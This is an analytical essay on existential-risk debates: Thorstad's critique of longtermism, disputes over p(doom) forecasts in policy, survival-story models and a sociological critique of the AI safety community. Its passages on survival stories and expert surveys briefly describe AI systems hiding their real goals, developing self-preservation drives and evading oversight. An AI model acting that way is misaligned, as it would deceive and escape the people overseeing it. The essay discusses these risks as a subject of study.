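Thorstad compares this to someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to do almost anything to survive. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

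*High risk, low reward* examines three reasons to expect risk to fall. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for instance more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already have at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so unity would multiply the number of people each of their governments cares about by at most twenty. This would help, but he thinks it would reduce risk by far less than is necessary.

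Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model offers a better reason. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. In the model, risk rises for a while and then falls. Thorstad ranks this among the best arguments for the hypothesis. But he points out that in the model the danger comes from consumption, while most pessimists think it comes from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous. For example, a machine that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it.

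The third reason is that people will settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence in control of Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". A Forum commenter replied that a Martian colony would have airlocks and advance warning of a pandemic. That is a fair point about pandemics, but those advantages would not help much against a hostile AI.

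Many people who work on AI safety have a different reason. They think an advanced AI that does not destroy humanity could protect it from other dangers. *High risk, low reward* leaves this argument aside as too complicated for one article, which is a serious gap. Thorstad answered it briefly in an October 2025 interview for the podcast *Into AI Safety*. He said that anyone who attributes such powers to AI needs to explain where they come from, and that the explanation is always a "singularity", in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it far surpasses people. He has argued elsewhere that this idea is poorly supported.

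His answer is incomplete. A system that detects new viruses or checks whether countries are complying with a weapons treaty would have to be reliable and widely used, but it might not have to be vastly more intelligent than people. It would also have to go on working, which is harder. Another of Thorstad's readers doubted that even a well-designed AI would keep to human values for several million years, or cooperate with AIs in distant colonies that had different values.

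Keeping risk low also requires generations to cooperate. If this generation runs a one-in-ten risk, 100,000 later ones must run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. Each generation has reasons to leave the sacrifice to others, and none can punish its successors for doing so. Ord praised this part of Thorstad's work and has himself suggested a constitution for humanity that would give each successive generation a smaller share of a fixed risk budget.

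### How much confidence in lasting safety is enough

Most of the published replies argue that it is enough to give lasting safety a reasonable chance, without believing in it. The EA Forum's *time of perils* entry credits Carl Shulman, a longtermist researcher, with a list of ways in which risk might fall towards zero, including space colonies and AI systems that enforce treaties for billions of years. A commenter on Thorstad's 2022 post gave the same list and said that Thorstad's conclusion requires more than 99 per cent confidence that humanity will never reach lasting safety.

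A reader of Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of blog posts, gave a numerical example of this. Suppose humanity faces ten centuries at 10 per cent risk and then a risk of one in a million per century, with Bostrom's billion people alive at a time. Cutting this century's risk by a hundred-millionth of its level then saves about 390,000 lives in expectation. (The reader's own total was higher because of an arithmetic error.) Even at a 5 per cent probability, this scenario contributes more than 19,000 expected lives, while constant risk gives 10. The prospect of lasting safety adds more to the expected value than constant risk does unless its probability is below about 1 in 39,000.

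*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a broader critique of Thorstad on the Forum, argues that assuming a constant risk is too pessimistic. A British government review of climate economics had assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, which leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The critique distinguishes dangers that persist, such as nuclear war, from dangers that humanity may face only once, such as the arrival of superintelligence. It gives lasting safety a probability of 5 or 10 per cent. When a reader asked why it should be 5 per cent and not 0.5 or 50, the author offered only a personal judgement, a habit that Thorstad calls the nontrivial probability gambit. On the blog reader's figures, however, even 0.5 per cent would be more than enough to give preventing extinction a high value.

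Other commenters observed that uncertainty about the level of risk makes the future longer on average. If the risk is equally likely to be 20 per cent in every century or 0.01 per cent in every century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is almost 50 per cent. With a constant risk of 10 per cent, about the average of the two, the chance is below 3 in 100,000.

This is correct, but it doesn't make preventing extinction more valuable. In Ord's model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains fv whether the risk is always 20 per cent or always 0.01 per cent, so the average gain is also fv. A long future is likely if the risk is always low, but then there is little danger to remove. A commenter on the 2022 post described overlooking this as "borrowing" the value of a safe world to justify preventing deaths in a dangerous one. The gain is larger only if there is some chance that the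 same world is dangerous now and safe later.

Thorstad accepted in 2022 that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils would, on many assumptions, make reducing risk astronomically valuable. He gave four answers:

1. He does not expect this objection to defeat longtermism alone. If someone thinks preventing extinction is 10¹⁵ times better than the alternatives, and gives the time of perils a probability of 10⁻⁵, the advantage shrinks to 10¹⁰. Doubts about moral theory, or about whether the future will be good, may then remove more zeros.
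2. The probability has to be for the right kind of fall. If risk drops to 0.01 per cent but returns to 20 per cent every fiftieth century, the future after the fall is worth about 240v instead of nearly 10,000v.
3. Longtermists still owe an argument for whatever probability they choose.
4. Without an argument, the probability should start very low, perhaps below one in a billion, because few quantities in nature rise sharply, fall almost to nothing and stay there for ever.

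The second answer is good, because many stories about future safety explain why risk might fall but not why it would stay low. The fourth answer is weaker. One commenter thought 1 in 100,000 so unreasonable that he offered to bet $1 against Thorstad's $2,000 that Thorstad would come to think the hypothesis more likely than not within ten years. He pointed out that risk has been low for most of human history, so a permanent rise to 20 per cent would be strange too. After others suggested that risk might also rise and fall repeatedly, he allowed that before looking at the evidence, one could perhaps be 90 to 99.9 per cent confident that the time of perils hypothesis is false, but not 99.999 per cent. That seems about right, and it leaves the hypothesis probable enough that the calculation depends heavily on the evidence about AI, which Thorstad's article leaves out.

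Ord also disliked the title of *Three mistakes*, which alludes to the philosopher Derek Parfit's "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". Parfit criticised how people ordinarily add up moral benefits, whereas Thorstad disputes how risk and population will change over time. Ord thought that these were different modelling assumptions and that calling them mistakes was slightly insulting. He is right that the two critiques differ, because someone who accepted all of Thorstad's corrections could still choose by expected value and fund other things. Crary would find that person no less mistaken than before. Ord suggested that a better critique might accept the estimates and question expected value itself, because so much of the total comes from unlikely outcomes, which is again the problem of fanaticism.

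### What present lives can justify

Ord wrote that if risk does stay high, the value of reducing it falls "from 'overwhelming' to just 'large'". If v is worth 8 billion lives and risk is constant at 20 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a hundredth, from 20 to 19.8 per cent, gains 80 million lives. Of these, 16 million are the lives of people already alive (0.2 per cent of 8 billion), so counting future people makes the benefit only five times larger.

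*High risk, low reward* concedes that some projects may be cheap enough to be worth funding for the sake of present people alone. This matters for AI because a catastrophe within decades would kill people who are alive today. In the earlier comparison with a health charity, spending $1 billion broke even if it had a 1 in 16,000 chance of saving everyone. If surviving this century is worth five centuries, as it is at a constant 20 per cent risk per century, the break-even chance falls to 1 in 80,000. That is slightly above the 1 in 100,000 that Greaves and MacAskill suggested as a lower bound. Thorstad's model therefore doesn't show that AI safety is a poor investment, provided the danger is real and the work reduces it.

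In the *Into AI Safety* interview, Thorstad said that existential risk is much lower than people in the field think, and that funders should spend less on reducing it and more on poverty and disease. That advice depends more on his doubts about the danger from AI than on his three corrections.

But the best policy for people alive today is not always the best one once future lives are counted. Parfit imagined one war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and another that kills everyone, and thought the second many times worse because it also prevents all future lives. Anyone who counts only present lives will think it about 1 per cent worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that one AI system has a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody and another has a 20 per cent chance of killing a tenth of the population. The expected deaths are 80 million for the first and 160 million for the second. A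 funder who can prevent only one of these disasters should prevent the second if only present people count, but the first if surviving this century is worth 1,000 centuries.

Delay raises a similar conflict. Suppose postponing a powerful AI system for ten years would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, saving 80 million present lives in expectation, but would also hold back medical advances that could have saved 100 million people. The delay is a mistake if only present lives count, but it is worthwhile if we count lives over even five centuries, because the reduction in risk is then worth about 400 million lives. So an AI company and a longtermist could agree on the chance of catastrophe and still disagree about whether to wait.

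### Whether the critique changed anything

Some readers changed their minds. One commented under the 2022 post that Thorstad had convinced them that reducing existential risk was less likely to have astronomical value than they had thought. The reader changed their mind after the argument appeared, cited it and gave it as the reason, and nothing else obviously explains the change, so this case passes all four checks for an effect on one person's opinion.

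The evidence for changes in institutions is much weaker. Thorstad joined Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre for research on longtermism and related questions, in 2020 and wrote both papers there. The institute published *Three mistakes* in its own series and, for a wider audience, Riley Harris's *Summary* of *High risk, low reward*. It clearly did not suppress his criticism, but research institutes normally publish their researchers' work, so this doesn't show that the institute changed its priorities.

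Ord did not think he had to revise his estimates. He replied that his 2020 book *The Precipice* had already explained that lowering risk in one century is worth less if risk is high in every century. The simple model was also Ord's. Thorstad had credited it jointly to Ord and Tom Adamczewski, but Adamczewski wrote on the Forum that he had only explained and extended Ord's unpublished draft. So at least one leading longtermist knew the result before Thorstad published it and still considered existential risk a priority, because he thought risk could fall.

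Arguments for AI safety that rely on present lives avoid most of Thorstad's objections, and they have become more prominent since 2022. Rapid progress in AI explains this change better than his objections do. Carey and Wiblin had already argued in 2015 that the probabilities were not tiny, and the people who make these arguments do not generally cite his objections as their reason. There is also no good evidence that any funder moved money because of his papers. In October 2025, Thorstad still described persuading funders to spend less on existential risk as something "we need" to do. He was planning a book, *Beyond Longtermism*, that would combine many modest objections in the way his first answer describes.

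The discussion may have affected Thorstad's article more than his readers' priorities. In 2022 he promised to acknowledge anyone whose comments materially changed the article. One reader asked what would happen if value grew with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space in every direction, and Thorstad calculated a rough answer of 60.5v. The published article has an appendix on cubic growth with the same figure.

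## The dispute over using probabilities of AI catastrophe in policy

Thorstad and his critics argued mostly about how much humanity would lose if it died out. A government deciding whether to regulate AI also has to consider how likely extinction is, and the figure it will hear most often is p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once called her views techno-optimistic because her figure was only 15 per cent.

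Other public figures' estimates differ more widely. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts the chance of catastrophe at zero, fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at about 50 per cent and Yudkowsky at almost 100. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who are still building the technology, have mentioned 10 to 25 per cent.

People who estimate the probability of AI doom may not be answering the same question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for estimating it. People also tend to leave out the date. Someone can consistently believe in a 3 per cent chance by 2100 and a 30 per cent chance over the next thousand years.

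In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, only one in ten of those invited, and found two clusters of opinion. One group thinks of AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The experts who knew least about safety research worried least, and Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. But the survey doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because people who already worry are more likely to read about them.

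### Three ways to justify a probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on any of these figures. They had no objection to such forecasts in academic work or in private decisions. A state that restricts people's freedom, however, owes them reasons they can examine, and they thought nobody could give such reasons for a p(doom). They considered three ways to justify a probability:

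- *Induction*: an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, who form a "reference class". For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. None of these shows how likely superintelligence is, or whether people would lose control of it.
- *Deduction*: astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know the physics that connects size to frequency and damage. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.
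- *Subjective judgement*: without a reference class or a theory, forecasters can only guess. Narayanan and Kapoor called the results "feelings dressed up as numbers".

A forecaster's record might still be a reason to trust their guesses about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that skill at predicting elections is weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction, and that nobody can score a forecast of extinction.

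They accepted that choosing a reference class always takes judgement, so their objection is one of degree. A reader of the essay suggested using encounters between peoples with unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, as a reference class. That choice implies a high risk, but it assumes that AI systems will behave like a separate people with interests of their own, which is what Field's two groups disagree about.

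Narayanan and Kapoor also gave reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the safety community a high p(doom) can be a way of showing commitment. These suspicions are reasonable, but their argument about scoring is weaker. Under the logarithmic score, which many forecasting contests use, anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens incurs an infinite penalty, so they thought that an unsure forecaster would report the higher end of her range. But a forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent should report the average, 5.05 per cent. This figure is correct, even though it is well above 1 per cent, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

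### The 2022 tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor cited the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, as evidence of how far estimates vary. Its 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for both accuracy and persuasive explanations. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers also tried paying participants for predicting one another's answers.

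The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 per cent or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1 per cent or less.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other, although participants had months to persuade one another and could earn money by doing so. This fits the view that there is too little evidence to change anyone's mind, but the format probably also contributed. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants recalled reading hasty notes from anonymous teammates and waiting more than a week for replies. About half the experts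 dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A follow-up study, however, traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

The same discussion gives two better reasons to distrust the medians. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9 per cent of the superforecasters, so the gap between the groups partly reflects who signed up. The institute also surveyed members of the public and found that their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when it asked for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. One of its employees plausibly expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two medians.

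Narayanan and Kapoor warned that published medians would influence later estimates and make them look more precise than they are. Something similar may be happening with AI systems. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models a standard survey question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and nine in ten answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the median was 5 per cent, the mean was 16 per cent, and the middle nine-tenths of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. An official who consults several chatbots could therefore mistakenly infer a consensus.

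### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor's most technical claim is that a forecaster could exaggerate every rare danger without anyone being able to tell from her record. They imagined two forecasters, F and G, who predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1 per cent. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who says 90 per cent scores ln 0.9 = −0.11 if the event occurs and ln 0.1 = −2.3 if it doesn't.

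G's habit affects only one question in a hundred, and usually worsens her score very little. If her floor is ε = 0.01, her average score is worse than F's by about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that it would take on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, for F to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring better than G. With the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, they estimated that it would take a trillion.

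These estimates assume that F and G answer different questions. Each forecaster's total then depends on luck with every question, and a great many questions are necessary before the luck averages out. But if F and G answer the same questions, they give identical answers to 99 in every 100 and get identical scores for them, so luck on those questions cancels. The difference that remains has a mean of about ε²/4 per question and a variance of about the same size. The number of questions necessary is then

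N ≈ 1.645² × variance ÷ mean² ≈ 2.7 × 4 ÷ ε² ≈ 108,000

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations for 95 per cent confidence. For the Brier score, the trillion falls to about 80,000. Among the 108,000 questions, roughly 1,100 would be about events with a true probability below 1 per cent, and only five or six of those events would happen.

No forecaster has a record anywhere near that long, so their conclusion holds for ordinary contests. But a test made up entirely of rare events could reveal the error, so calling it undetectable is too strong. They also imagined one forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 1 per cent and another who puts it at one in a million. Suppose the two disagree in the same way about 300 unrelated disasters. If 1 per cent were right for all of them, the chance that none happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So if none happened, this would count heavily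 against the first forecaster's judgement of rare events, though she might still be right about AI.

### Whether governments can do without the numbers

An employee of Metaculus, a forecasting website, replied that everyone makes claims about the future, and that people who avoid probabilities only make their claims vaguer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommended policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers could take "negligible" to mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

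To show how numbers make a disagreement clearer, the employee imagined someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million. This person sees a 1 per cent chance of an AI-enabled cyber-attack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures contradict one another, because a 1 per cent chance of reaching a one-in-a-thousand risk makes the total risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the person's stated estimate. The mistake supports the case for numbers, because nobody could have found it if the person had said "very unlikely" each time.

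The employee also argued that forecasts make people accountable, because others can see who keeps getting AI progress wrong. Forecasts can change with the evidence. In December 2021 the Metaculus community gave a 34 per cent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By 11 February 2022, when some commentators still ruled out an invasion, it gave 70 per cent. The invasion began on 24 February. This is good evidence that forecasts can help with wars, which have many precedents, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted that they can.

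A reader of the essay objected that uncertainty applies to both sides of the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That is also a claim about probability, and it has no better reference class than p(doom). They promised to argue for it in a later essay but gave no reason for it in the first. The reader agreed that policies should do good even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do good if it is high.

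In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to a related worry by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) puts it on the other side. Price, a philosopher who used to direct research on existential risk at Cambridge, argues that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before we may ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure. Its engineers, who had no large trials to rely on, thought the real chance was about 1 in 100. Price says decision makers often have to work with rough and contested estimates.

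Price is right about when to take a danger seriously, but his principle doesn't determine how to respond to it, and delaying a launch is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a whole technology. He answers the Pascal's mugging objection by noting that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answer relies on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

Doubt about methods also makes it hard to defend very low estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that when an expert calculates a tiny risk, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If A means that the argument is sound, the full probability of a disaster X is

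P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a mistake, in which case the risk is 1 per cent. The possibility of a mistake then adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody has a model for this added risk, but someone who is sure that the risk from AI is one in a million has to assume that the added risk is tiny.

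A government may not need a precise figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that banning more powerful models would halve the risk of extinction but hold back medical advances that would have saved 10 million people. If the risk is p, the ban saves an expected 0.5 × p × 8 billion lives, so it is worthwhile when p is above 0.25 per cent. The median AI expert and the median superforecaster would both support it, even though their estimates differ eightfold. A minister who counts only lives and rejects the ban is implicitly assuming that p is below 0.25 per cent. He could also reject it because he thinks a state has no right to impose such a ban on such poor evidence, which is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

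But "halve" is also a guess, and another reader of the essay noticed that it can't be derived from p(doom). A person's p(doom) already includes assumptions about what companies and governments will do. If a forecaster says 1 per cent because she expects strict regulation, her figure becomes wrong when a minister reads it and decides that regulation is unnecessary. He needs estimates of the risk both with and without the policy.

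### Building an estimate from survival stories

One way to make p(doom) less of a bare guess is to break it into parts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends tracing how particular hazards could lead to harm and estimating how likely each scenario is. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and ask how humanity might survive. They consider four ways:

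- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If s₁ to s₄ are the chances that each one saves us, given that those before it have failed, then

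P(doom) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

The table shows what the formula gives for five of their imaginary people.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
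| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne conclude that anyone who dismisses the risk must be unreasonably confident in these stories. They also calculate that a person who gives each story a 5 to 25 per cent chance would have a p(doom) of roughly 24 to 81 per cent. The lower figure should be 32 per cent, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

The method's sensitivity to its inputs is a bigger problem than arithmetic slips, which are easy to correct. Giving each story a 75 per cent chance produces a p(doom) of 0.39 per cent, about the same as the median superforecaster's, while giving each a 58 per cent chance produces 3.1 per cent, close to the median AI expert's. (The tournament asked only about extinction by 2100, whereas *AI Survival Stories* looks thousands of years ahead and includes the loss of human autonomy.) The second result is eight times the first, but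 nobody has evidence good enough to tell 58 per cent from 75.

It is also easy to forget that these probabilities are conditional. The moderate optimist may think that oversight works half the time, but it will probably do worse if alignment has failed because AI systems hide their real goals. If oversight has a 20 per cent chance of working in that case, the moderate optimist's p(doom) rises from 6.25 to 10 per cent.

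In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung, a philosopher in Bochum, argues that the list of stories may be incomplete, which would instead make the estimate of p(doom) too high. For example, many superhuman AI systems with conflicting goals might hold one another in check, much as no single person has taken over the world. One could define oversight broadly enough to include this case, but that doesn't help if nobody considered it when estimating the chance of oversight. If this fifth story has a 50 per cent chance of coming true after the others fail, the moderate optimist's p(doom) halves to 3.1 per cent.

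Dung therefore treats the method as giving an upper bound. The traditional method multiplies the probabilities of each step in an argument that AI will destroy humanity. It gives a lower bound, because it can miss other routes to disaster. He suggests using both methods and treating a lower bound above the upper one as a sign of error. This is a useful check, but the results are bounds only if the guesses behind them are right. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay tried the traditional method with five steps and got 0.95 × 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.15, or about 1 per cent. He then preferred a figure nearer 1 in 10,000, because predictions of the apocalypse and detailed stories about the future have a poor record. These general doubts lowered his estimate about a hundredfold, far more than any single step in the calculation.

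Cappelen and colleagues accepted the fifth story and agreed that their method strictly gives an upper bound, but they doubted that it overestimates the risk by much. They offered an analogy: if you list the reasons why a friend might miss your party, you may forget one, but the real reason will probably be on your list. That is true because people know from many parties why guests stay away. Nobody has similar experience of surviving superintelligence, so the analogy depends on the reference class that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing.

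### Forecasts that have come due

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Language models also scored higher than expected on three tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Across all four milestones, superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and they were about equally accurate across all the questions. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend.

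The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey of its regular panel in April and May. The median forecasts were that, by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert up to about three and a half hours, with 80 per cent reliability. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had.

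These results weaken one piece of advice from Narayanan and Kapoor, that anyone who uses such estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. On AI, the superforecasters did worse. But this doesn't make the experts' 3 per cent right, because an estimate of extinction has two parts:

P(extinction) = P(powerful AI arrives) × P(extinction, if it arrives)

Faster AI progress is mainly evidence about whether artificial general intelligence will be built, rather than whether it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster on the 2026 panel already gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Raising this to 100 per cent would by itself increase an extinction estimate by only a quarter, for instance from 0.38 to 0.475 per cent. The chance of extinction if artificial general intelligence is built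 might also rise, since people would have less time to prepare, but no benchmark measures by how much.

The tournament's data support this. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. The forecasters most and least worried about AI also agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run questions, and when two groups make the same forecasts, the outcomes can't show which group is right about extinction. The accountability the Metaculus employee hoped for therefore works for claims about AI progress but, so far, for little else. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

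### Effects on forecasting and policy

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted forecasters to concentrate on milestones and economic effects and to publish their reasons. The panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 does both. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first three surveys covered AI progress, scientific discovery and adoption, and produced more than 460,000 words of explanation. The institute knew of the argument, because its research director, Ezra Karger, had commented on a draft of the essay. But the 2022 tournament had already asked short-run questions and published long explanations, which the essay praised. The panel therefore passes the first check but fails the fourth, because the institute was continuing what it already did. The institute's project on forecasting low probabilities fails the first check, because it was under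 way in 2023, before the essay appeared.

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) comes closer to what a policymaker needs. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, worked with the institute to ask 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what they would expect to happen if AI reached certain levels of ability. METR's stated reasons were to interpret its test results and to find out where experts disagree, so the project fails the third check for the essay's influence.

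A smaller criticism had a much clearer effect. After the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced the panel's first results, readers found a fault in how the institute had framed and reported a question about three scenarios for AI progress. One reader discussed the fault with the institute, which then revised both the report and the announcement. This case very probably passes all four checks. The criticism changed how the institute presented one forecast, but the institute continued forecasting.

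It is harder to credit the essay with changing policy documents, because some of the most influential ones had left out p(doom) before it appeared. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor admired its bluntness while disagreeing with it. The Future of Life Institute had called for a pause in a letter two months earlier, also without giving a probability. Price records that by that autumn existential risk from AI had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Apart from AI companies' thresholds and risk reports, the warnings that reached governments that year seem to have depended more on who signed them than on anyone's estimate.

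## The sociological charge of a closed community, and what publication data show

If warnings about AI reached governments in 2023 because of who had signed them, it matters how the signatories came to agree. They may have examined the evidence separately and reached similar conclusions, or they may have read the same books, taken money from the same donors and hired one another. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in First Monday in April 2024, argues for something closer to the second explanation. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, wrote it with four colleagues at Princeton, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang.

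### Four places where the community makes its knowledge

Every science has an epistemic culture. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who popularized the term in the 1990s, found that particle physicists and molecular biologists have very different ways of deciding what counts as a result. Saying that AI safety has such a culture is therefore not in itself a criticism. Ahmed and her colleagues asked how people had built AI safety's culture and how its ideas had spread so quickly to newspapers and governments.

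They began in 2022, while Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was becoming a major donor. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had often met people with these interests. She told Hendrix, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), that they were tightly clustered but outside the mainstream, and that she expected the new money to change this. Some computer science professors used grants from the FTX Future Fund to buy themselves out of a term's teaching, and saw the money as a grant like any other. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast interview, she said the team started from that fund when they looked at who does AI safety work. The study examines four places where the community recruits people and produces knowledge:

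- *Forums and career advice*: the careers website 80,000 Hours lists jobs by cause and ranks causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Newcomers join forums and campus groups and read much the same books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*.
- *Forecasting*: members estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The community also has its own polling organisations, which supply journalists and officials with figures on how many people fear extinction.
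- *Research papers*: people post work on forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly because they think the matter is urgent.
- *Prize competitions*: prizes attract newcomers, but the organisers choose the questions and the judges.

These activities reinforce one another. A student looking for career advice may find a forum, read a forecast there, and become convinced that time is short. A prize pays for her first project, and the next student reads her write-up. She never has to convince anyone who doubts the whole idea. The 2022 forecasting tournament shows why this could matter, because many of its experts had been to effective altruism meetups.

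The study describes how agreement could spread without good evidence, but it can't show that this happened, because people with well-founded views also recommend books to one another. It also doesn't show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields, because Ahmed and her colleagues chose to study one community in depth and left AI ethics aside. A comparison would have been useful, since their own paper came from a fairly small circle. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the First Monday issue it appeared in, told Hendrix that the papers in the issue had been hard to publish elsewhere. Earlier reviewers had often found them too negative about the computing community, so the contributors reviewed one another's work. Safety researchers give a similar reason for posting on their own forums.

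Ahmed's later remarks are more critical in some ways and more sympathetic in others. By May 2025, when she gave the talk announced in Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025), she was calling the result an "epistemic monoculture" and had preliminary findings from interviews with people who work on alignment. But she told Overthink that most of the people she had interviewed were earnest, that some did not consider themselves effective altruists or longtermists, and that she did not want to discard everything the community was working on.

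*Monoculture* may be too strong a word. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports that the 17 experts interviewed for it disagreed more than an outsider might expect. This only partly answers Ahmed, because people can disagree about how AI will develop and still share the assumption that extinction is the main thing to worry about.

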